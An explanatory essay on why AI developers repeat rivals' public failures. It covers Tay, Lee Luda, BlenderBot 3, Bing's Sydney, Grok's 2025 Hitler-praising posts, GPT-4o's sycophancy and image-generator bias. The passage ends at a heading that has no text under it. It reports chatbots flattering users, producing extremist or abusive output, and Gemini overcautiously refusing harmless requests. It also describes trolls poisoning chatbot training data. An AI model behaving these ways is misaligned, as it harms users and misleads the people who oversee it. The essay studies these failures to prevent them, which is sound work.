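# Why AI developers repeat failures that a competitor has already made public

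## What a repeated failure is, and how a lesson passes between developers

AI developers, the companies that train AI models or release products built on them, sometimes ship a product that fails in much the same way as a competitor's product had already failed publicly. Examples include chatbots that turn abusive, image generators that misrepresent people of some races, search tools that confidently state falsehoods, and chatbots that flatter or harm the people who confide in them. Sean McGregor described this problem before ChatGPT was released. In *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020), which introduced a public catalogue of AI harms called the AI Incident Database, he wrote that companies "repeatedly make the same mistakes" because the field has no collective memory of its failings.

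Microsoft's Tay and xAI's Grok failed publicly in similar ways, nine years apart. Microsoft launched Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016, as a chatbot with the persona of a 19-year-old American woman that picked up language from the people who talked to it. Within hours Tay was denying historical events and blaming ethnic groups for them, and Microsoft shut it down after 16 hours, according to Digital Watch's *Not just bugs*, a short history of misbehaving chatbots. Two days after the launch, Vanian (2016) reported an apology from Microsoft's head of research in *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*. In July 2025 Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler" on the same platform, by then called X. xAI blamed a faulty update, which was also live for 16 hours, as Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific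 behavior'* (2025) reported.

Someone at xAI had very likely heard of Tay. So either the lesson of Tay was of no use to the people building Grok, or something kept it from reaching them. To decide which, we need a definition of a repeated failure that excludes loose resemblances, and an account of how a lesson passes from one company to another.

### When a failure counts as repeated

A repeated failure is a failure at one developer of a kind that another developer had already suffered, recently and clearly enough for the second to know about it. Four conditions have to hold:

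1. The first failure was public.
2. Its cause was at least partly known.
3. The rival had time to act before its own release.
4. The rival's product was similar enough for the lesson to apply.

Tay and Grok meet the conditions of publicity and time. They also meet the condition of cause, since Microsoft said in 2016 that a coordinated group had understood how Tay learned and had exploited it. Their similarity is less obvious because the mechanisms differed. Tay absorbed its manner from conversations, while xAI traced Grok's behaviour to lines in its instructions. One of those lines told the model to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, so it followed hateful posts in a thread instead of declining to. But both bots answered strangers in public and took their tone from them. That is similar enough for the lesson that developers should assume hostile users will set the tone, and test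 with hostile users, even if Microsoft's code would not have helped xAI.

A weaker candidate shows why the similarity condition is needed. In May 2024 Google's AI Overviews, which put a machine-written summary above search results, advised people to eat rocks and add glue to pizza sauce. Laptop Mag's *What Google failed to learn from Microsoft's most offensive AI chatbot* treated this as a repeat of Tay, since both products had taken in bad material from the internet. But AI Overviews was summarising pages that the search engine had found, including satirical sites and an 11-year-old Reddit comment. A filter for abusive language, an obvious remedy after Tay, would not have blocked the advice about glue. The comparison holds only if the lesson of Tay was "be careful with the internet", which is so broad that nearly every language model failure would count as a repeat of an earlier one.

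The time condition also excludes failures that happen at nearly the same time. If two developers ship the same flaw in the same month, neither has failed to learn from the other. The flaws may have a common cause, meaning a shared method, data source or incentive that produces the failure independently at each developer.

Incident records do not group a company's failure with a competitor's repetition of it. McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022), in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, proposed that the AI Incident Database group recurrences as "variants" of a known incident if they share its causes, produce similar harms and involve the same systems. A rival's chatbot is a different system, so its failure is recorded as a new incident. Categories based on technical cause could link such cases, but Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*,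 found that nobody has applied any one set of categories to the whole database. They also list whether to count recurring failures as one incident or many as an unsolved problem in the field. For now, anyone who wants to find failures repeated between companies has to compare cases by hand.

Feffer, Martelaro and Heidari (2023) paired similar incidents in *The AI Incident Database as an Educational Tool*. They paired Google's photo software, which tagged Black people as gorillas in 2015, with Meta's software, which labelled videos of Black men as primates in 2021. They also paired Tay with a chatbot from the South Korean startup Scatter Lab that used offensive language with LGBTQ and disabled people in 2020. Their list includes a failure repeated by the same company, Tesla, whose cars hit stationary emergency vehicles in 2018 and a stationary roadworks vehicle in 2022 while on autopilot.

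Microsoft also repeated itself. It accidentally put Tay back on Twitter on 30 March 2016, a week after the launch, and the bot posted about drugs, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*. In 2023 its Bing search chatbot, which called itself Sydney, declared its love to a *New York Times* columnist and became abusive. After the Sydney story, SecurityWeek's *Epic AI Fails And What We Can Learn From Them* describes two Google failures from 2024, the historically absurd images in February and the rock-eating advice in May. Those two failures may reflect haste at Google, but they are too different to count as a repetition.

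Lists of repeated failures often mix cases where a developer repeated a rival's failure with cases where it repeated its own. These cases are evidence of different problems because the developers had different information. A company that repeats its own failure already had the logs, the engineers and the internal diagnosis, so a lack of information is unlikely to explain the repeat. A rival had only what the first company and the press chose to publish.

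### How developers make and release a chat model

To apply a lesson about a chatbot, a developer has to build it into the training data, a training score, an instruction, a filter or a test.

In pretraining, engineers train a model to predict the next piece of text in an enormous body of writing, much of it from the web. This base model can continue a racist rant about as readily as a recipe. Further training teaches it to answer questions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how that company does this. It first fine-tunes the base model on examples of ideal responses written by people or existing models. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model produces responses to a prompt, reward signals score them, and an update makes the higher-scoring kind more likely. When the scores are based on human ratings, the method is called reinforcement learning from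 human feedback, or RLHF. OpenAI combines many signals, including whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users, and their relative weights shape the model's behaviour. Adding one signal can therefore unintentionally weaken another's influence.

The deployment layer is everything in the product except the trained model: search, memory, filters, the code that routes requests, and the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message. Filters are usually smaller models that screen inputs and outputs. Sidhu and colleagues describe several tiers of filters, with fast checks during the conversation, slower ones on whatever the fast checks flag, and periodic reviews of the logs. Developers add these safeguards to those in training so that the failure of one does less damage. The International AI Safety Report (2025) calls this strategy defence-in-depth.

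A developer can change the layer around a model faster than the model itself. When an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o flatter its users in April 2025, the company first softened the effect by editing the system prompt. Restoring the previous model took about another 24 hours. Changing what a model has learned requires another round of training.

OpenAI listed several kinds of pre-release tests: automated evaluations on fixed sets of questions, hands-on sessions in which experienced staff try to get a feel for the model, safety evaluations, and A/B tests, in which a small share of users gets the new version and the company compares their reactions with everyone else's. Only some of these were launch-blocking, meaning that a bad result stops the release. In spring 2025, the blocking tests dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users, while measures of hallucination (confident falsehood) and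 deception were used more to track progress. A developer can therefore know of a failure, and even measure it, without having a rule that a bad result delays the release.

Developers also stage some releases. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos Preview model only to a group of cyber defenders and providers of critical software, and said that general release of such capabilities would have to wait for stronger safeguards. Ordinary updates move faster. OpenAI finished rolling out the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users in two days.

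### Five steps from one company to another

Industrial safety researchers call learning from other organizations' experience "vicarious learning", and they have mostly found that it is difficult. ESReDA's *Barriers to learning from incidents and accidents* (2015), guidelines from a European association of safety specialists, divides learning from an accident into reporting, analysis, planning a correction, carrying it out and monitoring whether it works. According to the guidelines, the learning is not effective unless every step is complete. Drupsteen-Sint (2014), in *Improving organisational safety through better learning from incidents and accidents*, used a similar five-phase model in a survey and three case studies, and found that even a minor problem in one phase impedes all the later ones.

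Those models describe how an organization handles its own incident. The steps are much the same between rival AI developers, except that the incident happens at another company. The first developer discloses the failure, and the rival then has to see that it applies to its own system, decide to act, have a remedy that works, and keep that remedy through later releases. A breakdown at any of these steps can lead the rival to repeat the failure, and it is hard to tell from outside which step broke down.

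To learn from a rival's failure, a developer needs to know its cause, and the rival holds that evidence. The embarrassing output is usually widely reported, which makes it easy to overrate how much has been disclosed. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that developers have full documentation of their systems but poor incentives to share some of what they find. Outside catalogues of incidents cannot fill this gap because, as *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) points out, they rely mainly on press coverage and have nothing like aviation's investigators. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) describes knowledge of AI failure modes as "learned in isolation and shared inconsistently, if at all".

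Legal reporting duties mostly cover more serious events than the failures discussed here. California's law on frontier models, SB 53, requires reports of events such as deaths or injuries from loss of control of a model, harm from catastrophic risks, and certain dangerous deceptions by a model. It would not require a report of a chatbot's racist posts. The European Union's AI Act covers more, including breaches of obligations that protect fundamental rights, but it too leaves out near misses. So for most of the failures in the record, the only detailed explanation is the one the developer chooses to publish in a postmortem, an account of what went wrong, why the developer missed the problem and what it will change.

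Even when the cause of a failure is public, someone at a rival developer has to read the account and recognize the same problem in their own work. ESReDA lists the feeling that "that couldn't happen to us" among the common obstacles to learning from others. It also lists a more legitimate difficulty, which is that a description of an accident in a complex system always loses context, and readers must work out how what remains applies to their own system. Feffer and colleagues argue that AI failures recur largely because practitioners do not know of earlier ones and so cannot imagine them in a new product. Their study was a classroom exercise at one university, in which students who browsed the incident database came away with a better sense of how large and severe AI harms are. That is some reason to teach with the database, but it is little evidence about what engineers at Meta knew in 2021.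 Ignorance is also an unconvincing explanation when the earlier failure is as famous as Tay.

A company may also see the problem and release the model anyway. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the new GPT-4o felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it because the users in the A/B test liked it, and later called this the wrong decision. A warning from a competitor's failure would presumably have had less influence than this one from inside the company. Drupsteen-Sint found the same weakness in other industries, where the bottlenecks were mostly in planning and evaluating improvements, so much of what investigations had found went unused.

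A developer that decides to act still needs a remedy, and after Grok's outburst it was unclear even where to look for one. xAI blamed the system prompt and said the underlying language model was not at fault, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*. But in a post on 12 July 2025, reproduced by Maginative, Musk wrote that several hours of work on the system prompt had not solved the problem, because too much "garbage" was coming in at the level of the foundation model. A competitor would have checked its prompts if it believed the company's statement, or started the far bigger job of cleaning its training data if it believed Musk. Remedies can also overcorrect. When Anthropic tested its Claude Sonnet 5 model in 2026, sycophancy (agreeing with or praising users beyond what is warranted) had fallen markedly compared with the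 previous Sonnet, but excessively discouraging or moralizing answers had become slightly more common.

The remedy then has to last. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year, and each involved new training that could have undone an old fix. Before releasing Claude Fable 5 in 2026, Anthropic found that the model had regressed in some conversations about suicide and self-harm. It addressed most of the regression through the system prompt and left correcting it in training to future models. Such a fix lasts only as long as the instructions stay in the prompt. At xAI, the instructions behind Grok's behaviour had already been retired ("deprecated", in the company's word) when an update to the surrounding code put them back into use.

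## Offensive and extremist chatbot output, from Tay to Grok

Tay, Lee Luda, BlenderBot 3, Bing's Sydney and Grok all embarrassed their developers with offensive output, but the cause was different for each bot. Tay learned from the people it talked to. Scatter Lab built Luda from private messages, and Meta trained BlenderBot 3 on text from the web. Sydney's behaviour drifted in long conversations, and xAI traced Grok's behaviour to a few lines of instructions. Fixing one of these causes can leave the others in place. For example, stopping a bot from learning from strangers doesn't change what it learned before launch.

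### Abuse learned from users, private messages and the web

Microsoft's research and Bing teams built Tay to study "conversational training", according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*. Microsoft promised on Tay's website that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets". Harvard D3's *TayTweets with Trolls* (2017) explains that Tay used people's replies to refine its model of conversation, so every user helped train it. Tay would also repeat what users told it to say, which required no learning. It soon denied the Holocaust and praised Hitler.

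Microsoft's experience before Tay had been misleadingly good, because its similar Chinese chatbot, XiaoIce, had never attracted such abuse. Peter Lee, the company's head of research, drew this contrast in his apology, *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), as Motherboard reported. He blamed a coordinated attack and promised to bring Tay back only when Microsoft could better anticipate malicious intent. Another developer could take from this the simple rule that a bot shouldn't learn directly from strangers.

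Scatter Lab followed that rule. It launched Luda on Facebook Messenger on 23 December 2020, with the persona of a 20-year-old female student, and more than 750,000 people used it within three weeks, according to Yonhap's *Chatbot Luda controversy leave questions over AI ethics, data collection* (2021). Users soon shared screenshots in which Luda called lesbians "disgusting". The company's chief executive, Kim Jong-yoon, denied that this was a repeat of Tay. He said in The Korea Herald's *CEO says controversial AI chatbot 'Luda' will socialize in time* (2021) that Luda would not immediately learn from its conversations and that the company would gradually teach it what was acceptable. Kim had expected people to harass the bot, and Scatter Lab had set it to reject certain keywords.

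But Luda could produce offensive replies without trolls teaching it to. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea*, an account of the privacy regulator's investigation, Scatter Lab trained Luda on about 9.4 billion messages from 600,000 users of KakaoTalk, the country's main messaging app. The company had collected them through its own apps, including one that analysed couples' chats for affection. It then put 100 million messages from women in their twenties into a database and programmed Luda to answer by choosing one of them. So when Luda sent a message expressing disgust at lesbians, it was probably repeating something a real person had once texted in private. Kim conceded that a keyword filter could not prevent every inappropriate conversation.

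Scatter Lab took Luda offline on 11 January 2021. In April the regulator fined the company 103.3 million won (about $92,900) for misusing personal information, a separate matter from the abusive language. Microsoft's account of Tay would not have helped Scatter Lab much, because it concerned what users might teach a bot after launch, and the prejudice was built into Luda before then.

Researchers elsewhere, several of them at Facebook, did take notice of Luda. Their paper, *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* (Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2021), cited it alongside Tay as a bot that hostile users could get to produce offensive text. The paper distinguished the "instigator (Tay) effect", in which a bot produces harmful content itself, from the "yea-sayer (ELIZA) effect", in which it agrees with harmful things a user has written. ELIZA was a 1960s chatbot that turned people's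 own words back on them. The paper's example of a yea-sayer was Zo, another Microsoft bot, which replied "Heck women" when a tester wrote that women exaggerate their problems at work.

Dinan and colleagues argued that better data and modelling might fix the instigator effect, but that a bot has to recognize what is going on in the conversation to avoid agreeing with hate. They published tests for developers to run before release, and warned that such tests can find particular errors but cannot prove that no others exist.

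Meta, formerly Facebook, built much of this into BlenderBot 3, which it opened to American adults on 5 August 2022. The technical report, *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022), named Tay as an example of what hostile users can do to a bot that learns from the public. BlenderBot 3 would collect feedback, but the model would not change while people were talking to it. Meta planned to filter out trolls and then retrain the model in large batches. A separate classifier and a list of keywords checked the user's messages, and checked each reply before the user saw it. If either flagged a problem, the bot changed the subject.

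*Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022) tested filtering by simulating users who sent messages and labelled them safe or unsafe. When all the users were honest, a classifier trained on their labels had an error rate of 4%. When half were trolls who usually gave the wrong label, the error rate rose to 31%. The best method cut it to 12% by comparing each user's labels with the predictions of models trained on other data, removing users who disagreed too often, and then removing suspicious single examples from the rest. Judging users by all their labels works because one wrong label may be a mistake, but a troll tends to give many.

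The same remedy raised the error rate from 21% to 28% against what Ju and colleagues called gaslight trolls, who send only offensive messages and mark all of them safe. That weakness mattered for the real product because people in the public demo did not label their own messages, so the researchers had to treat every message as if its sender had marked it safe. Even so, methods that drew on a user's whole record detected trolls better in the real conversations too.

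Meta had therefore learned from Tay and developed a method based on that lesson, but its bot still produced antisemitic stereotypes within days. Fortune (2022) reported on a screenshot from the journalist Jeff Horwitz that appeared to show the bot describing Jews as "overrepresented among America's super rich". Meta had not yet retrained the model on the public's conversations, so trolls cannot have taught it this. The stereotype more likely came from the model's original training text, which included a large collection of Reddit discussions, or from a page the bot had found by searching the web. The sentence contains no slur, which may be why it got past the filters.

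Two years earlier, Meta's own bot Blender had produced the line "I think the Jews are terrible people!", according to Campaign Against Antisemitism's *Meta cleans up new chatbot*.

BlenderBot 3 was a much milder failure than Tay. Joelle Pineau, who ran Meta's fundamental AI research, called the offensive replies "painful" in a note added to Meta AI's (2022) launch post, but defended the public demo as necessary research. Of the 260,000 bot messages that received feedback, users had flagged 0.11%, or a little under 300, as inappropriate. With thousands of people trying the bot, even that low rate was enough to supply the press with screenshots.

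### Sydney's drift in long conversations

Microsoft launched Bing's chatbot in February 2023. *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts* recounts that Microsoft had instructed the bot to keep its internal alias, "Sydney", secret. The bot's outbursts were mostly personal, and OnMSFT judged them nothing like Tay's racism.

The failure also came about differently. A chat model retains no memory of a conversation between messages, so the software sends it the exchange so far each time, and the model continues the text in keeping with it. After an hour of provocation, that text consists mostly of the provocation and the model's own increasingly strange replies.

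Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge*, a post about the first week of public testing, said the trouble came in sessions of 15 or more questions, some of which lasted two hours. Microsoft suggested two causes: a very long chat could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and the model sometimes reflected users' tone. The company thought most users would never see this because it took a lot of prompting.

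Soon afterwards, in another post titled *The new Bing & Edge*, Microsoft limited people to five turns per session and 50 per day, where a turn is one question and one reply. After five turns, the user had to start a new topic, and the software cleared the old conversation. The limit affected few people, since the vast majority found their answer within five turns and only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. The model still tended to mirror people, but shorter conversations gave it less to mirror. Microsoft then raised the limit to six turns and said it planned to increase it further.

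Microsoft shipped both Tay and Sydney, and its Bing unit worked on both, so a competitor's secrecy cannot explain Sydney's failures. The narrow lesson from Tay, about what a chatbot permanently learns from users, did not cover Sydney, which could go wrong within a single conversation and was reset when that conversation was cleared. But Microsoft had also seen with Tay that many people will provoke a chatbot for fun, and this applied to Sydney too. Yet the company wrote in 2023 that it had not fully envisioned people using Bing's chat for "social entertainment", which is much of what people had used Tay for.

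### Sixteen hours of Grok

Grok's July 2025 failure began with changes that xAI made in public. On 4 July, Musk announced that the company had improved Grok "significantly". PolitiFact reported that over the holiday weekend xAI added instructions to Grok's published system prompt to assume that media viewpoints were biased and not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims. The Decoder dates the "politically incorrect" instruction to 6 July.

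The change that xAI later blamed came afterwards and was not public. xAI (2025) said that at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July it updated code that prepares X posts for the model, and that the update unexpectedly added a set of old instructions to the prompt. The instructions described Grok as "maximally based" (internet slang for unapologetically blunt) and extremely sceptical of mainstream authority. They also told it to mention any news related to a post, match the post's tone, and reply as a human would.

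By 7:53 the next morning, Pacific time, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*, had reported complaints, but these were about the edits to the published prompt. That same morning, xAI noticed "undesired responses" and began to investigate while Grok kept posting. Mazurov (2025), in *Grok Is the Latest in a Long Line of Chatbots*, described how Grok named Hitler as the best person to deal with "anti-white hate" and repeatedly suggested that people with names it took to be Jewish were disproportionately common on the political left.

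At about 3:13 p.m., xAI switched off Grok's replies on X, citing "increased abusive usage". The update had been live for 16 hours, and xAI had known for at least the last three that something was wrong.

xAI explained the incident publicly in stages. By about 6 p.m. Pacific time on 8 July, Grok's account had posted that xAI was removing the inappropriate posts and had acted to ban hate speech "before Grok posts on X", according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025). Late that day, the company deleted the "politically incorrect" line from the published prompt, according to *Grok praises Hitler, gives credit to Musk for removing "woke filters"*. On 9 July, Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". xAI published its full statement, which included the old instructions, late on 11 July.

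To find out which instructions were responsible, xAI ran what it called ablations and other experiments. In an ablation, engineers remove one part of a system, here a line of the prompt, and see whether the behaviour goes away. The company identified three lines as the culprits:

- a line describing Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct"
- a line directing it to understand the post's tone, context and language and reflect them in its response
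- a line directing it to reply "just like a human" and keep the reply engaging

xAI said these lines led Grok to put being engaging ahead of its other values and to reinforce whatever leanings users had already brought out in a thread, including hate speech.

xAI deleted the old instructions, rewrote the surrounding code, and tested Grok on simulations of the threads that had set it off. It also reported adding new monitoring and pre-release checks, and promised to publish the bot's new prompt. It had promised better transparency and reliability in May as well, after someone changed Grok's prompt without authorization, in a statement that Gruber (2025) quoted.

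There is decent evidence for xAI's diagnosis. The company reported no trouble in its other services using Grok models, which suggests the problem was specific to the bot on X. The worst output also followed the code update, not the weekend's edits to the published prompt. But the diagnosis is incomplete. The three lines don't mention Jews or Hitler, so that content had to come from the posts Grok was answering or from the model's training. xAI emphasized the posts, but Engadget reported that some of the Nazi references came without any prompting, which wouldn't happen if the bot were only echoing its users.

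The role of the weekend's "politically incorrect" line is harder to judge. Some observers blamed it at the time, and xAI's decision to delete it suggests that the company suspected it too. But The Decoder found that the revised prompt again encouraged politically incorrect claims, provided Grok had empirical evidence for them. The experiments may have ruled out the line as a cause, or xAI may simply have wanted to keep it.

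### How far Grok was "Tay again"

Mazurov presented Grok as the latest of many chatbots to turn Nazi, and many people compared it with Tay. The comparison is fair as a description of the output, because both bots praised Hitler in public on the same social network.

Tay and Grok failed for only partly similar reasons. Both bots took their tone from strangers, but Tay's conversations changed its model, so Microsoft could not have fixed it by deleting a few sentences. xAI blamed text that it had added to Grok's prompt, and its main fix was to delete that text. A rule against learning from strangers would have prevented much of Tay's offensive output but, if xAI's account is right, none of Grok's.

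Sydney is the closer precedent. In February 2023 Microsoft had described a model's tendency to reflect the user's tone as a cause of bad behaviour, and one of the instructions that xAI blamed in 2025 was for Grok to reflect the user's tone. Microsoft's remedy, a limit on turns, would not have helped with a bot that answers a single post in a thread that is already hateful. But its diagnosis was public and covered the cause that xAI described. So did the yea-sayer effect, which Dinan and colleagues had named four years before the Grok incident. Their kind of test, in which a developer shows the bot a hateful statement and checks whether it agrees, fits the Grok case well.

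xAI did have tests of roughly this sort. Its statement describes evaluating a new model by itself, then connecting it to the bot and testing Grok's prompt and tools against "the distribution of personas on X". This time, though, the model had stayed the same and the code around it had changed. xAI did not explain whether it had run those tests on the 7 July update, or how they had missed the problem if it had. So the idea of testing with hostile users had probably reached xAI, and what failed was applying it to this particular release.

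A check on finished replies could have caught much of this output, whatever its cause. BlenderBot 3 had such a check in 2022, and Meta described publicly how it worked. After the shutdown, xAI announced that it had acted to ban hate speech before Grok posts, which suggests that Grok had no effective check of this kind on 8 July. Meta's check let through a politely worded stereotype about rich Jews, but a reply in which a bot calls itself MechaHitler should be much easier to catch.

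## Racial and gender bias in image generators

Image generators have failed publicly in two opposite ways. In 2022 OpenAI's DALL·E 2 drew builders as men and flight attendants as women. In February 2024 Google's Gemini drew Black men in Nazi uniforms and women as popes. Google's failure came from trying to avoid the kind of bias OpenAI's model had shown. Developers therefore have to learn from both a rival's failure and the side effects of the usual remedy.

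### How bias gets into the pictures

A text-to-image model learns from a huge number of captioned images, many of them from the web. If most of the pictures captioned "doctor" show men, the model will mostly draw men when someone asks for a doctor.

The captions add their own skew. People tend to mention race or gender when it strikes them as unusual, so they might caption one photo "engineer" and another "female engineer". *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (Balestrio, 2026) describes earlier research on CLIP, a model that many image generators use to match words with pictures. In that research, CLIP applied the plain label "person" more readily to white and male faces, and marked race or gender for everyone else. A prompt for "an engineer" will therefore tend to produce people like those whose captions said only "engineer".

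Filtering training data can make gender bias worse. OpenAI removed explicit images from DALL·E 2's training data and reported in *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* that models trained on filtered data sometimes generated more men and fewer women. The company later explained in its *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) that women appear disproportionately in the sexual images that such filters remove. Removing those images therefore also removes many of the model's examples of women.

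The model may then exaggerate whatever skew remains. Most generators use a setting called guidance, which makes images match the prompt more closely but vary less, and this favours the most typical picture. The effect differs by occupation, though. *Fair Diffusion* (2023) compared images from the open model Stable Diffusion with LAION-5B, the web dataset it was trained on. The gender skew for "coach" was about the same in both, and for "designer" it was smaller in the generated images. For "teacher", the data was nearly balanced but the generated images were skewed.

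Racial and gender bias matters most when the prompt doesn't specify race or gender, as in "a photo of a surgeon". The picture has to show somebody, so the model generates a person's apparent race and gender from patterns it learned in training.

### One audit in numbers

In *Stable Bias*, Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues asked three systems for portraits of people in 146 occupations. To avoid assigning a gender to imaginary people, they first generated a reference set from prompts that named a gender and an ethnicity, and sorted those images into 24 clusters by appearance. They then matched each occupational portrait to the cluster it resembled. They also ranked the occupations by the share of women among US workers and split them into fifths. The table gives the percentage of portraits that fell into clusters associated with the word "woman".

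| Occupations, by share of women in the US workforce | US workers | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 2 | DALL·E 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 7.5% | 8.5% | 5.3% | 1.4% |
| Middle fifth | 47.1% | 32.2% | 23.1% | 6.0% |
| Fourth fifth | 68.4% | 54.3% | 46.3% | 21.6% |
| Highest fifth | 86.8% | 83.0% | 78.3% | 56.3% |

In the middle fifth of occupations, ranked by their share of women, women make up 47.1% of the workforce. They appeared in about 32.2% of Stable Diffusion 1.4's portraits of these occupations, about 23.1% of Stable Diffusion 2's, and only 6% of DALL·E 2's. DALL·E 2's figure is lower than women's actual share of the most male-dominated occupations.

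Women hold 68.4% of the jobs in the fourth quintile, but all three systems drew them less often than that, so the models were not simply exaggerating whichever gender was in the majority. A general default to men, which models could learn from captions, fits these numbers better.

The clusters are only a stand-in for gender, but a second method gave a similar result. When another model captioned the portraits, about 20% of the gendered captions for DALL·E 2 mentioned a woman, while women made up 47% of workers in those occupations.

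### OpenAI's remedy: rewriting the prompt

OpenAI knew about the bias when it released DALL·E 2 to a limited group in April 2022. It published a document on the model's risks and limitations that included the examples of builders and flight attendants, according to *No quick fix*, from America's Black Holocaust Museum. In July, OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* announced a new technique that applied whenever a prompt described a person without specifying race or gender. In OpenAI's internal evaluation, the technique made users 12 times more likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds.

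OpenAI did not explain how the technique worked, but users soon found out. Richard Zhang of Adobe Research entered the unfinished prompt "a person holding a sign that says". DALL·E 2 drew a Black woman holding a sign that read "BLACK", as New Scientist's *AI art tool DALL-E 2 adds 'black' or 'female'* (2022) reported. Software had evidently added a word to the end of the prompt, and the model drew it as the text of the sign. OpenAI then confirmed that it was adding a race and gender to "underspecified" prompts, with weights based on the world's population.

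This is prompt rewriting, in which software changes a user's request before the model sees it. It works roughly like this:

1. A user asks for "a portrait of a firefighter".
2. The software checks whether the prompt describes a person and leaves race or gender open.
3. If so, it picks a race and gender at random, using whatever weights the developer has chosen.
4. It adds them to the prompt, which might become "a portrait of a firefighter, Asian, female".
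5. The model draws what the new prompt describes, and the user sees the picture without the added words.

The model has not changed and would still favour men if given the original prompt. The remedy therefore works only where the developer can change the user's prompt before it reaches the model.

The evidence on how well the remedy worked is mixed. The Daily Beast's *Image generators like DALL-E are mimicking our worst biases* reported that pictures of people became more equal. But Luccioni and colleagues began their project in early 2023, after OpenAI introduced the remedy, and still found DALL·E 2 the least diverse of the three systems. They used OpenAI's programming interface and could not tell whether any rewriting was taking place, so either the remedy was weak or they were testing the model without it. OpenAI's claim of a twelvefold improvement does not settle the question without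 a starting point, since a rise from 2% to 24% would qualify.

In October 2023, OpenAI had ChatGPT expand vague requests to DALL·E 3 into detailed prompts that specified more diverse people. The company also tried having another language model rewrite the prompts a second time, which raised the score from 64.0 to as much as 77.1 on an internal scale of how closely the results matched its ideal. OpenAI launched without the second rewrite, citing trade-offs that included speed.

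### The same bias in Stable Diffusion

For an investigation published in 2023, Bloomberg reporters used Stable Diffusion to generate more than 5,000 images of workers and of people associated with crime. They concluded that the model amplified real-world stereotypes, according to Online Journalism Awards' *Uncovering bias in two leading AI systems*. *Stable Diffusion may amplify biases in its training data* reports that women appeared in 7% of the images of doctors and 3% of those of judges. In the US, women are 39% of doctors and 34% of judges.

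Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, could easily have known about this kind of bias, since OpenAI had published the problem and disclosed that a remedy existed. Yet Stable Diffusion 2 was more skewed towards men than version 1.4 in every row of the table above. OpenAI's remedy did not suit an open model, because anyone can download Stable Diffusion and run it on their own computer, with no company server to rewrite the prompt. To fix the bias for those users, Stability AI would have had to change the training data or the model itself. This looks like a repeated failure in which the company had the warning but little use for the available remedy.

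### Overcorrection at Google, Meta and Adobe

In early February 2024, Google added a feature to its Gemini app that generated images of people. It turned the feature off about three weeks later, after users shared historically inaccurate images and critics including Elon Musk called the company "woke" (Morris, 2024, *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*).

Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, published a fairly candid explanation, *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, on 23 February 2024. Raghavan wrote that Google had tuned the feature to avoid "some of the traps we've seen in the past", including violent and sexual images. Google also wanted people who asked for football players or a dog walker to see a range of ethnicities. But the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range", and the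 model became so cautious that it refused harmless requests. Raghavan gave "a white veterinarian with a dog" as an example of a prompt that Gemini should have followed.

Raghavan did not say whether this "tuning" meant rewriting prompts, training the model, or both. But prompt rewriting shows how such a remedy overcorrects. "A German soldier in 1945" does not mention race, so a check that looks only for racial terms treats it like "a firefighter" and adds an ethnicity at random, even though the place and date already largely indicate it. The check needs exceptions for prompts whose context implies race or gender and for prompts that already specify either one.

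In *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024) measured how much accuracy image generators lose when a diversity instruction makes no exception for historical subjects. They collected 756 records of groups who took part in historical events, with each group's racial or gender make-up drawn from Wikipedia. They asked DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion to draw these groups, first without and then with an instruction to show people from diverse groups, and used a classifier to label which of seven racial groups appeared in each picture. Without the instruction, DALL·E 3 was correct about whether a given racial group should appear about 64.9% of the time. With it, that fell to 56.6%.

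The study also tested a remedy. Before DALL·E 3 generated an image, a language model looked up who had taken part in the event and added those facts to the prompt. Accuracy rose to 68.6%, higher than with no diversity instruction at all. The study came out five months after Gemini's failure, but the remedy needed only a language model and a way to search Wikipedia, both of which Google had. The extra step takes time, though, and OpenAI had already declined to add a second rewriting pass to DALL·E 3 partly for that reason.

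On 1 March, more than a week after Google's pause, Meta's Imagine was still producing similar pictures, according to Axios' *Meta AI creates ahistorical images, like Google Gemini* (2024). It drew a group of Asian women when asked for people in American colonial times, and only women when asked for professional American football players. Meta had blocked some words, including "Nazi" and "slave", and Imagine did not respond to "pope". But it did respond to a request for a group of popes, and drew some of them as Black. Blocking a word prevents some embarrassing pictures but doesn't make the system's other pictures more historically accurate.

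Adobe's Firefly made the same mistakes as Google's Gemini. In *Adobe Firefly repeats the same AI blunders as Google Gemini*, Albergotti (2024) reports that Firefly generated images of Black soldiers fighting for Nazi Germany and of Black men and women at the constitutional convention of 1787. When he explicitly asked for an old white man as a comic book character, Firefly drew one, but also drew a Black man, a Black woman and a white woman. Adobe replied that Firefly was not meant for photorealistic depictions of historical events, and that the company could correct such errors by retraining the model or adjusting filters.

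### Did Google ignore the earlier lesson?

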